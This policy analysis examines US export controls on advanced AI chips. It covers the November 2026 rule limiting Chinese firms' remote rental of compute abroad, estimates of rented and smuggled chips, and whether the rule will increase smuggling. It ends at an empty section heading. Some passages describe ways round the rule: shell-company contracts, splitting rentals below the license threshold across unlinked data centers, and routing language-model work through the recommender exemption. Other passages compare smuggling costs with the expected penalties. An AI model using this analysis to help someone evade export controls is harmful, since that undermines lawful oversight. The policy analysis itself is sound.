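# Would Ending Chinese AI Firms' Access to Rented Chips Increase Smuggling, and What Could Prevent It?

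## How Chinese AI firms obtain advanced chips

The United States bars companies from selling its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China because officials fear they would speed up the development of Chinese military and surveillance systems. For four years, the controls applied to the physical chips but not to remote use, so Chinese firms could legally rent the chips in Malaysia or Japan. The remote-access rule, a US regulation in force since November 19, 2026, blocks much of this renting. Whether firms that lose access to rented chips will turn to smuggled ones depends first on how much they rent and what alternatives they have.

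### Chips and training

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most leading AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which designs them and pays foundries, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to make them.

To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text or other data through it and adjusts its billions of internal numbers a little at each step. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the work across thousands of chips, joined by fast links that let them share results. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 GPUs, and cites expert estimates that the number could reach the millions by 2030. Running a finished model for its users is called inference. It also takes many chips, but how fast a chip reads its memory often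 matters more for inference than how fast it does arithmetic. The processing capacity used for training and inference is called compute.

### The controls up to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses. To export a controlled item, a company needs an export license from BIS, which permits it to send that item to a particular recipient. BIS announces in advance whether it will review applications case by case, which gives applicants a real chance, or under a "presumption of denial," which means it refuses nearly all of them. Resales also require a license, so a Singapore dealer needs one to resell a controlled server to a buyer in Shanghai. While the chip controls cover a whole country, BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names particular foreign organizations,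 such as companies and institutes, that may receive controlled goods only with a license.

The first broad chip controls came in October 2022. They covered chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100, then a standard training chip. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which nearly matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and its successor, the H100, but stayed legal because their links were slower. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the newsletter ChinaTalk tries to count every chip within China's reach, estimates that Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the following year.

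BIS closed that gap in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the new rules kept the license requirement for all of China but changed the test for which chips need a license. Slower links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then built the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025. The Hudson Institute reports that the administration allowed H20 sales again in July and approved exports of the H200 in December.

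The formal rule followed on January 15, 2026. In the Federal Register (2026), BIS moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is, roughly, a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 is under both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, is over the TPP limit. The exporter must also certify that:

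- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the shipment.

The easing covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for its own data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. Renting far better chips in another operator's Malaysian data center required no license. In the same month, members of Congress were pressing to restrict such rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the easing and this push as mixed signals about Washington's aims.

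### The routes to compute

Chips differ widely in power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. A B200 is about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H20 is about 0.15. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, so it understates the usefulness of a chip like the H20, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than an H100 at inference.

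In the first half of 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million worldwide.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China, including in the US | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
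| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, since the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. It leaves out the H200 because ChinaTalk could not confirm any orders. Licenses for that chip reportedly allow at most 75,000 per customer (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Chinese demand is also uncertain. Beijing has pushed its technology companies toward domestic chips, and *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, calls Beijing's response to the H200 offer lukewarm. Some firms, including TikTok's creator ByteDance, have recently turned to a cheaper option, training models on large numbers of linked Nvidia chips meant for desktop computers (Liu, *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*).

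Chinese-made chips come mostly from Huawei, whose two main Ascend models make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. It is unclear whether they deliver their advertised speed in practice. The research group Epoch AI expects the gap with Nvidia to last through this decade, even if Huawei keeps to its plans, because Nvidia can use denser manufacturing processes than Huawei can.

Two further routes are illegal. The first is smuggling, which means physically bringing controlled chips into China. Estimates of its scale vary widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, well above ChinaTalk's. The second is proxy fabrication, in which a restricted firm has a foreign foundry make its chips by ordering through another company, as Huawei did with TSMC. The table has no row for proxy fabrication because ChinaTalk counts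 all Ascend chips as Chinese-made.

### Why renting was lawful

The legal position predates the chip controls. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determined that supplying computing capacity is a service the export rules do not cover. A company had asked whether the rules applied to cloud computing and whether a provider had to inquire about its customers' nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) cited that determination in addressing a follow-up question about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

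The October 2022 controls covered goods, software and technology that cross a border. They did not cover renting a cloud provider's chips, which stay where they are when a customer rents them. In 2023, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found only one way to restrict rentals under the existing rules, which was to use the controls on what "U.S. persons" may do to support certain foreign activities. CSET doubted this would work well, because a foreign cloud company could keep Americans off its China sales team and no provider had a duty to find out where its customers were.

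Exporting American chips to data centers abroad often requires a license. Tan points out that BIS could also have made those licenses conditional on the data center's owner not renting to Chinese firms, but it never did so. BIS could not have done this inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export and requires no export license, even if the company is a subsidiary of a Chinese parent.

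Accounts differ on how far this was an oversight and how far a choice. Tan suggests several reasons why officials might have left the route open. It kept Chinese developers paying American suppliers, gave US intelligence agencies a possible view of their work, and left Washington a restriction it could impose later. In *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole in it. By then officials had become less patient with the practice. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well as the best American models. Within weeks the enforcement arm of BIS was drawing up a list of countries where Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips. In *US reviews China's remote access to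 Nvidia chips*, Stanciuc (2026) called this unusual because the activity was legal.

### How much Chinese firms rent

The best-documented deals are fairly small. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 5,750 H100-equivalents. Tan judges this enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. That is fair by 2026 standards, but this would have been a serious cluster not long ago. Its arithmetic speed equals that of about 18,000 A100s, not very far short of what GPT-4 needed if it was trained on A100s, as is widely believed.

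In December 2025, Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, made a larger deal, agreeing to pay $1.2 billion for access to a Japanese cloud provider's 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British cloud company, and rented 2,304 B200s from it in Norway (summarized in Dina, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, 2026). The newspaper later put Nscale's leases to Chinese customers at about $3 billion, including 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Tencent in Indonesia (summarized in AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026).

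If a GB300 counts the same as a B200, these four deals total about 64,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rentals. Most of the rest is in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, and ByteDance have trained their latest language models. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips are there. The biggest uncertainty is a single cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges many thousands of times. The simulation's median, 1.03 million H100-equivalents, is therefore based on informed guesses.

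King instead calculated upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent chips out, and the capacity that American AI labs use. That left about 9 million that Chinese firms could in principle have rented. The rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed add up to 670,000, which is the lower bound, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. Both estimates date from the first half of 2026, and the trade has kept growing since. Much of the capacity in Southeast Asia is under contracts of five to seven years.

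The distance between China and these data centers does not seem to make the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, although ChinaTalk says it probably does. Training needs fast connections between chips in the same data center, but an extra fraction of a second before a progress report reaches a developer in Beijing matters little. Chinese rules on sending data abroad are a likelier obstacle, though they have not stopped ByteDance or Alibaba.

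The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimated in December 2026 that American data centers provide about 13% of China's remote access to chips. The remote-access rule does not cover this access. Rogelberg reported that the group attributes most of that share to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. At the B200 rate, that is 150,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 25,000 to 500,000. The upper end would exceed ChinaTalk's count of all the foreign chips that China has bought legally.

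These figures also allow a rough check on the total. If 60,000 Blackwells are more than half of the American share, and that share is 13% of the total, Chinese firms rent between 1.15 and 2.3 million H100-equivalents worldwide. That is higher than ChinaTalk's median, as expected for a later date, but the estimate depends on a ByteDance figure that could be several times too high or too low.

According to Tan, the American share is small because Washington can more easily collect intelligence on computing done in the United States. Some of what ByteDance rents there may have little to do with Chinese AI development, because the company still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

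## What the November 2026 rule closes and leaves open

Under the remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will give Chinese firms remote use of a large amount of compute. Renting out computing capacity still does not require a BIS license. In the rule's text, BIS presents the new requirement as a logical extension of an older control. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send such chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

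### Who needs a license

The data-center provisions form a new section of the export rules, 744.24. They apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, and they cover both the chips and the servers built around them. A supplier needs a license if the receiving data center will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That group includes China and Hong Kong. The requirement also covers compute provided indirectly, such as through a reseller.

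American ownership of the data center does not remove the license requirement either. The same rule separately requires a license for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia, and exempts US-headquartered companies from that requirement if the supplier files reports. The exemption does not cover the data-center provisions. Oracle can therefore receive chips at its site in Johor without a license, but not if those chips will serve ByteDance.

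The supplier must have "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the shipment. In the export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the supplier ignored known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A server maker that ships thousands of chips to a Japanese cloud provider, after newspapers have reported the provider's contract with Tencent, would struggle to claim it didn't know. A supplier that made proper checks and was deceived by a convincing lie would have a much stronger defense. The rule also requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

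Foreign-made products are often exempt from US export rules when controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. That exemption does not apply here, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that builds controlled chips into its own server in Taiwan needs a license, just as an exporter of loose chips would.

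The rule also covers chips that are already in place. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought its chips in 2025 to serve local banks and now wants to rent them to Alibaba. The operator needs a license even though the chips stay where they are, because US export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. A company that bought the site later also needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale.

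Operators that were already renting this much compute to Chinese firms before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that fail to get one will "face future export restrictions." This threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that is content with the chips it already has. However, BIS also says it may add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

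How much renting will stop in February depends on how BIS decides the applications. It has promised to review them case by case, whereas a Chinese firm that wants to own the same chips in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. The regulation is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may then revise the text.

### The threshold in chips

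A license is necessary only above 12 million "aggregate TPP." The export rules define a chip's total processing performance as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts, by convention, as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' advertised speeds already include this factor. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The aggregate is the sum of the results for all the chips.

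Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity," a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications, and the export rules do not count it. Half of 1,979 is about 989, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives 758 chips. The same calculation for other Nvidia chips, from the company's published specifications, gives these results:

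| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300 rack) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Four GB200 racks total 11.5 million, just under the threshold, while three of the newer GB300 racks exceed it. The GB300 racks count for more because Nvidia sped up the chip's 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly for inference. The two chips are equally fast at 8-bit arithmetic, which is more relevant to training, so a developer that wants to train models and stay under the threshold is better off with the older racks.

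The larger known deals are all far above this level. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia and ByteDance's 2,304 in Norway are each about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are at least 45 times. Yet 758 H100s are enough to train a strong model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model, one of the best open models at its release in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s could do that in about five months. TPP measures speed rather than total work, so the threshold does not limit how long a firm may run such a cluster.

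To stop operators from splitting a large contract among several buildings, BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers," which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the buildings can be far apart. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might treat those sites as one, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

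It is less clear whether different customers' compute is counted together. If a data center rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, the total is above the threshold but neither company's share is. BIS refers to compute provided to "an entity," which suggests a separate limit for each customer, but elsewhere in the same text it refers to "companies," which suggests one limit for all of a data center's Chinese customers combined. Under the second reading, a small Chinese start-up could lose access because a larger one rents chips in the same data center. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues for comments, so BIS may still settle this.

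### What stays open

**Data centers on US soil.** The rule covers data centers "wherever located," but it does not apply to chips that a company buys and runs in the United States, because those chips are never exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. They may also rent from American providers, as ByteDance already does on a large scale.

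This makes the United States the easiest lawful destination for a firm that has lost its chips in Malaysia. But Chinese firms would have to compete with American AI companies for the same data centers and electricity, and few could replace tens of thousands of chips by February. They would also be putting their most valuable work where US agencies can most easily observe it and where one new law could cut them off. A company with no other source of Blackwell chips may still accept these terms.

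Without a license, a firm may rent up to the threshold of 12 million TPP from an operator, and may apparently do so from many operators at once. Each contract would be lawful if the data centers are not linked. This would suit small experiments, and also inference, since copies of a finished model can run in separate places. It could not realistically replace everything that Chinese firms now rent, which ChinaTalk estimates at about 1 million H100-equivalents, because that would take well over a thousand unlinked data centers.

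Training one large model this way is also difficult because the chips must constantly share results, although researchers have developed methods that need much less communication and can work across distant sites. A firm that connected ten small clusters to train one model would arguably have created linked data centers and so lost the benefit of the threshold. But this would be hard to detect, because each operator would see only a customer with 700 H100s and ordinary network traffic, and would have no reason to know about the other nine clusters.

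**Recommendation systems.** BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. It says these do not pose the same national security threat. The companies that rent the most chips also run the largest recommendation systems. ByteDance needs enormous numbers of chips to choose what TikTok's users see, and Alibaba and Tencent have similar needs. They can lawfully keep doing this work on rented chips abroad, with no limit on quantity.

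The exception could also free chips in China for language models. A company that now runs recommendations on its own chips there could move that work to Malaysia and use the chips at home for language models. Nothing in the provisions on data centers seems to prevent this, since the chips in Malaysia would be used to recommend videos. Running the language models on the exempt chips would be unlawful, because the operator would then be providing compute for a use that needs a license. However, the same Nvidia chips can do both jobs, and some newer recommendation systems use the same type of neural network as language models. An operator can measure a customer's power use and network traffic but normally cannot see what the chips are computing. To enforce the exception's limits, BIS would need operators to do more than accept the customer's description of its work.

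**Hidden Chinese ownership.** Whether the rule covers a company depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. ByteDance and many other Chinese technology companies have registered their parent companies in the Cayman Islands, but this does not exempt a company with headquarters in Beijing. Moving the headquarters might exempt it. On a plain reading, the rule no longer covers a start-up whose founders, management and parent company have settled in Singapore, even if it began in China and still has Chinese shareholders. Small firms have made such moves before, but ByteDance or Alibaba would have to relocate the whole company, and the Chinese government would probably object.

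A Chinese firm that stays where it is can rent the chips only by hiding its involvement, for example by having a Singapore company sign the contract and pass on the access. This would still break the rule, which also covers indirect access. The safeguard is the operator's know-your-customer checks, which must look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, including stakes too small to require a license. A shell company whose owner on paper has no apparent Chinese ties could still pass. The operator may also be reluctant to look closely at a customer that pays on time, although deliberate ignorance is risky because it can count as knowledge under the legal definition.

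These openings differ greatly in size. A firm that loses its rented chips could legally turn to American data centers or the recommendation exception, each of which could absorb a large amount of displaced demand. The threshold is useful mainly to small developers. Concealment could supply much more compute, but only to firms willing to break the rules, and a firm willing to rent chips through a shell company may also be willing to buy them through one.

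### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct solution. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its authority. That law lets the government control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to a controlled item over a network.

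With this authority, BIS could require a license for the rental itself, regardless of when the chips were shipped or whether they had crossed a border. It could in principle regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Texas the same way as in Johor. The bill would only permit BIS to write rules on remote access, so the American route would stay open until BIS issued them. BIS would also have to decide which chips, customers and quantities to cover.

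The definition of cloud services is in dispute in the Senate. Some providers rent out bare machines on which customers run whatever they like, which is what Tencent bought in Japan. Others sell finished software, such as a bookkeeping program or a chatbot, that runs on the provider's chips. A narrow definition would cover only the first kind, so a provider could avoid the controls by packaging computing power as a software product. A broad definition would let BIS apply export controls to many ordinary business services, even if it never chose to.

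The Senate has not passed the bill. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote on November 12 that this bill or similar legislation would probably move forward, but warned that poorly designed restrictions would damage American interests. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among the legislation to come. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again in the House.

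The remote-access rule may have reduced the pressure for a law. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" toward keeping chips out of the wrong hands. But it is unclear whether BIS has the authority the rule depends on, and the bill would remove most of that doubt.

### Whether BIS had the authority

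The House voted to give BIS the power to restrict remote access, though BIS may have had that power all along. Doubt about whether it did goes back to the agency's 2009 determination on cloud computing. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS also said in several opinions that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, provided they cannot download it. The firm thinks the new rule "materially narrows" these positions but does not entirely overturn them.

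BIS has a good case for its authority over new chips. Shipping a chip to Malaysia is clearly an export or a reexport, and BIS has long made licenses depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. Since October 2022, for instance, it has required licenses for many items going to supercomputers in China. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, but BIS claims authority over them because their makers use American technology. The November rule keeps that claim worldwide.

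The argument is harder to make when an operator rents out chips it already has. BIS relies on the principle that a change of use or user is a transfer, which has a firm basis in the 2018 law. But an operator could reply that it bought the chips to sell cloud computing and is still doing so. BIS itself described cloud computing as a service in 2009. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a new customer amounts to a new use of the chips.

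BIS's legal case is weakest for services that began before the rule and have continued since. They involve no new shipment and no new customer, so it is hard to identify the transaction that a license would authorize. This may explain why BIS threatens these operators with future export restrictions and does not say outright that continuing would be a violation. BIS clearly can refuse to license an operator's future purchases, and for most operators that threat is strong enough that the legal question makes little practical difference.

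In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese firms used remotely. That status depends largely on how one reads the November 2023 control. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS described the control as a license requirement for exports *to* Chinese-headquartered companies, but in the November rule it describes the same control as covering exports *for* such companies. If a cloud provider ordered a cluster to ByteDance's specifications and rented all of it to ByteDance, one could say that the chips were exported "for" ByteDance, even though the cloud provider received and kept them. On that reading, some rentals that almost everyone considered lawful would have needed a license from the beginning.

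The evidence is mostly against such a broad reading. BIS did not enforce it for three years, even as newspapers repeatedly reported large rentals. As late as the summer of 2026, observers found an official review of Chinese remote access unusual because the activity was legal. But the uncertainty still creates a problem for operators. To keep a Chinese customer after February 17, they must apply for a license, and the application will describe an arrangement that BIS might consider a past violation.

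The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This probably does not affect the rule's validity, since BIS issued it under its own powers, but BIS must interpret and enforce a complicated text that other agencies drafted.

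A court may never decide these questions. Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations, so an operator would have to show that BIS acted entirely outside the 2018 law or violated the Constitution. It would also be suing the agency whose permission it needs to buy more chips.

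## The argument that lost rentals turn into smuggling

Unless BIS grants licenses freely, Chinese firms will start losing rented chips in February 2027. The case for expecting them to replace those chips illegally has four premises:

1. Chinese firms will want about as much compute after the rule as they did before it.
2. The lawful substitutes are worse than rented Nvidia chips, or too scarce.
3. Illegal routes to those chips exist and can grow.
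4. The expected penalty is small compared with what the chips are worth.

If all four are true, some of the lost compute will return as smuggled chips or through proxy fabrication. They don't show how much will return, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### Who makes the argument

The Institute for Security and Technology published the clearest version of this argument in February 2026, nine months before the rule. It warned that firms losing cloud access might try to buy hardware instead, which could put more pressure on "physical diversion, gray markets, or smuggling pathways." The institute presented this as one of several plausible outcomes, did not estimate its size, and did not state the argument's premise about penalties.

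The House Select Committee on the CCP made a broader claim in a report that also came out before the rule. It argued that where US law does limit access to tools, chips or cloud services, Chinese firms turn to evasion and deception. The committee stated the premise about penalties openly, finding that weak enforcement and limited penalties fail to deter violations. Yet its recommendation to close the cloud route does not mention more smuggling as a possible result.

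People who want to restrict rentals usually want action against smuggling too. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, backed both the Remote Access Security Act and a bill that would require chipmakers to build in safeguards against diversion. He also asked senators to check whether BIS has enough staff. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network urged Congress to pass the same two bills, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an AI developer, asked Washington in September 2026 to crack down on both rentals and smuggling, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition* reviews the remote-access loophole and argues for more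 BIS funding.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) proposed whistleblower rewards and a 64% increase in the BIS budget in response to smuggling that was happening while renting was still legal. The full package of cloud restrictions, whistleblower rewards and a larger BIS therefore mostly combines separate proposals. Its advocates usually only imply that restricting rentals makes the other two more urgent.

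### What one firm would pay

Tencent's deal in Japan costs $1.2 billion for 15,000 chips, or $80,000 per chip. If that contract runs for three years, a firm renting 1,000 B200s at the same rate would pay about $27 million a year, or roughly $3 per chip per hour.

According to the Select Committee, ByteDance was reported to be deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion, which puts the purchase price at about $70,000 per chip, including servers and other equipment. If a smuggler charges 1.5 to 2 times that, the price is $105,000 to $140,000. The lower end is probably more realistic. CNAS cites an order of 2,400 smuggled H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, when lawful buyers paid about $30,000 to $40,000 per chip in a complete server.

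The buyer has other costs. Suppose customs officers seize one chip in ten at the buyer's expense, and 3% of the chips fail each year with no manufacturer to repair them. To keep 1,000 chips running, the firm must buy about 1,200 for three years of use or 1,300 for five. Data center space and electricity might add $4,000 per chip per year.

| Way of getting 1,000 B200s | Total cost | Cost per year |
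|---|---|---|
| Renting for 3 years | $80 million | $27 million |
| Smuggled at 1.5 times list price, used for 3 years | $138 million | $46 million |
| Smuggled at 1.5 times list price, used for 5 years | $157 million | $31 million |
| Smuggled at 2 times list price, used for 3 years | $180 million | $60 million |
| Smuggled at 2 times list price, used for 5 years | $202 million | $40 million |

Smuggled chips cost between 1.2 and 2.3 times as much as rented ones, and the firm must pay most of the money upfront. This comparison depends on the length of Tencent's contract. If it runs for only two years, the rent is $40 million a year, and smuggled chips that last five years cost the same as renting or less.

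On these numbers, a firm that could rent lawfully had little financial reason to smuggle. After the rule, it has to compare the price of smuggled chips with what the compute is worth to it. A start-up that can barely afford $27 million a year will probably give up some of its plans, but a company the size of ByteDance could pay double if cost were the only obstacle.

Penalties also affect whether smuggling is worth the risk. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. A smuggler who buys a chip for $70,000 and sells it for $105,000 earns at most $35,000 and risks a fine of up to $210,000, so the fine outweighs the profit only if the chance of paying it is above one in six. If the chip sells for double the list price, the chance must be above one in four. Nothing suggests that the chance has been close to that high. According to CNAS, China has long smuggled American technology,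 and this has rarely led to civil or criminal penalties, while the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million at a time when BIS had $55 million a year for all its export enforcement. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American or allied police can arrest.

BIS can seldom collect a fine from a buyer in China, but it can cut that buyer off from lawful supplies. ByteDance rents chips in the United States, can apply to buy H200s and still owns part of TikTok's US business, so it has much more to lose by getting caught than an obscure start-up does. The premise about penalties is therefore stronger for middlemen and small firms than for the companies that rent the most. But a large company can also avoid buying smuggled chips itself by renting them from a Chinese data center without asking where they came from.

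### How much smuggling it would take

Suppose the rule takes away *R* H100-equivalents of rented compute, and Chinese firms replace a share *s* of it illegally. Their net loss is:

(1 − *s*)*R*

Smuggling rises if *s* is above zero, but the restriction still reduces China's compute unless *s* reaches 1. People often mistakenly treat any increase in smuggling as proof that the restriction has failed.

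Without the 13% or so in American data centers, which are exempt, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's rentals comes to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggled chips (452,000) and of China's total compute (2.84 million) then give the following results if Chinese firms lose all of it:

| Share replaced illegally (*s*) | Extra smuggled compute | Increase over the smuggled total | Fall in China's total compute |
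|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 90,000 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 225,000 | 50% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 450,000 | 100% | 16% |
| 1 | 900,000 | 199% | 0% |

To replace even half of the lost rentals, smugglers would have to bring in as much compute as they have in all the years since the controls began, and do it quickly, on top of their existing business. In B200s, that is 180,000 chips, which would cost about $12.6 billion at list price and $19 to $25 billion smuggled. This would take five operations the size of an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers from the American company Super Micro into China, which Feith describes as potentially the largest export-control case in US history.

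Larger estimates of existing smuggling make this look easier. With Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, smuggling would have to increase by 68%. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarizes data from the research firm of that name, which indicate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, this would be over a million H100s. If smugglers have already moved that many, moving another 450,000 is possible.

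The loss may also be smaller than 900,000. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. At Tencent's price of $80,000 per chip, this is about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because some of the business is only delayed and some would have started later. But the delays and cancellations suggest that the rule began to affect contracts within weeks.

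If firms also replace a share *l* of the loss legally, the net loss falls to (1 − *s* − *l*)*R*. A large *l* weakens the restriction just as smuggling does, but it leaves less demand for smugglers to meet.

Experts disagree about whether total compute is the right measure. American policy has mostly tried to keep China a generation behind in chips, but *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) argues that it should aim to keep America's total compute ahead of China's. Judged by total compute, a restriction that doubles smuggling but still cuts China's compute by 16% has partly worked.

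Ending rentals would work much better with enforcement against smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, estimates that the compute installed in the United States would be 6 times what Chinese firms can use in 2027. It estimates that strong enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licenses, would raise that ratio to 12. Applied to Rhodium's ratio of 6, the table's percentages imply that the loss of foreign rentals alone would raise it to about 9 if nobody replaced the lost compute, and only to about 7 if smugglers replaced half.

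### Smuggling while renting was legal

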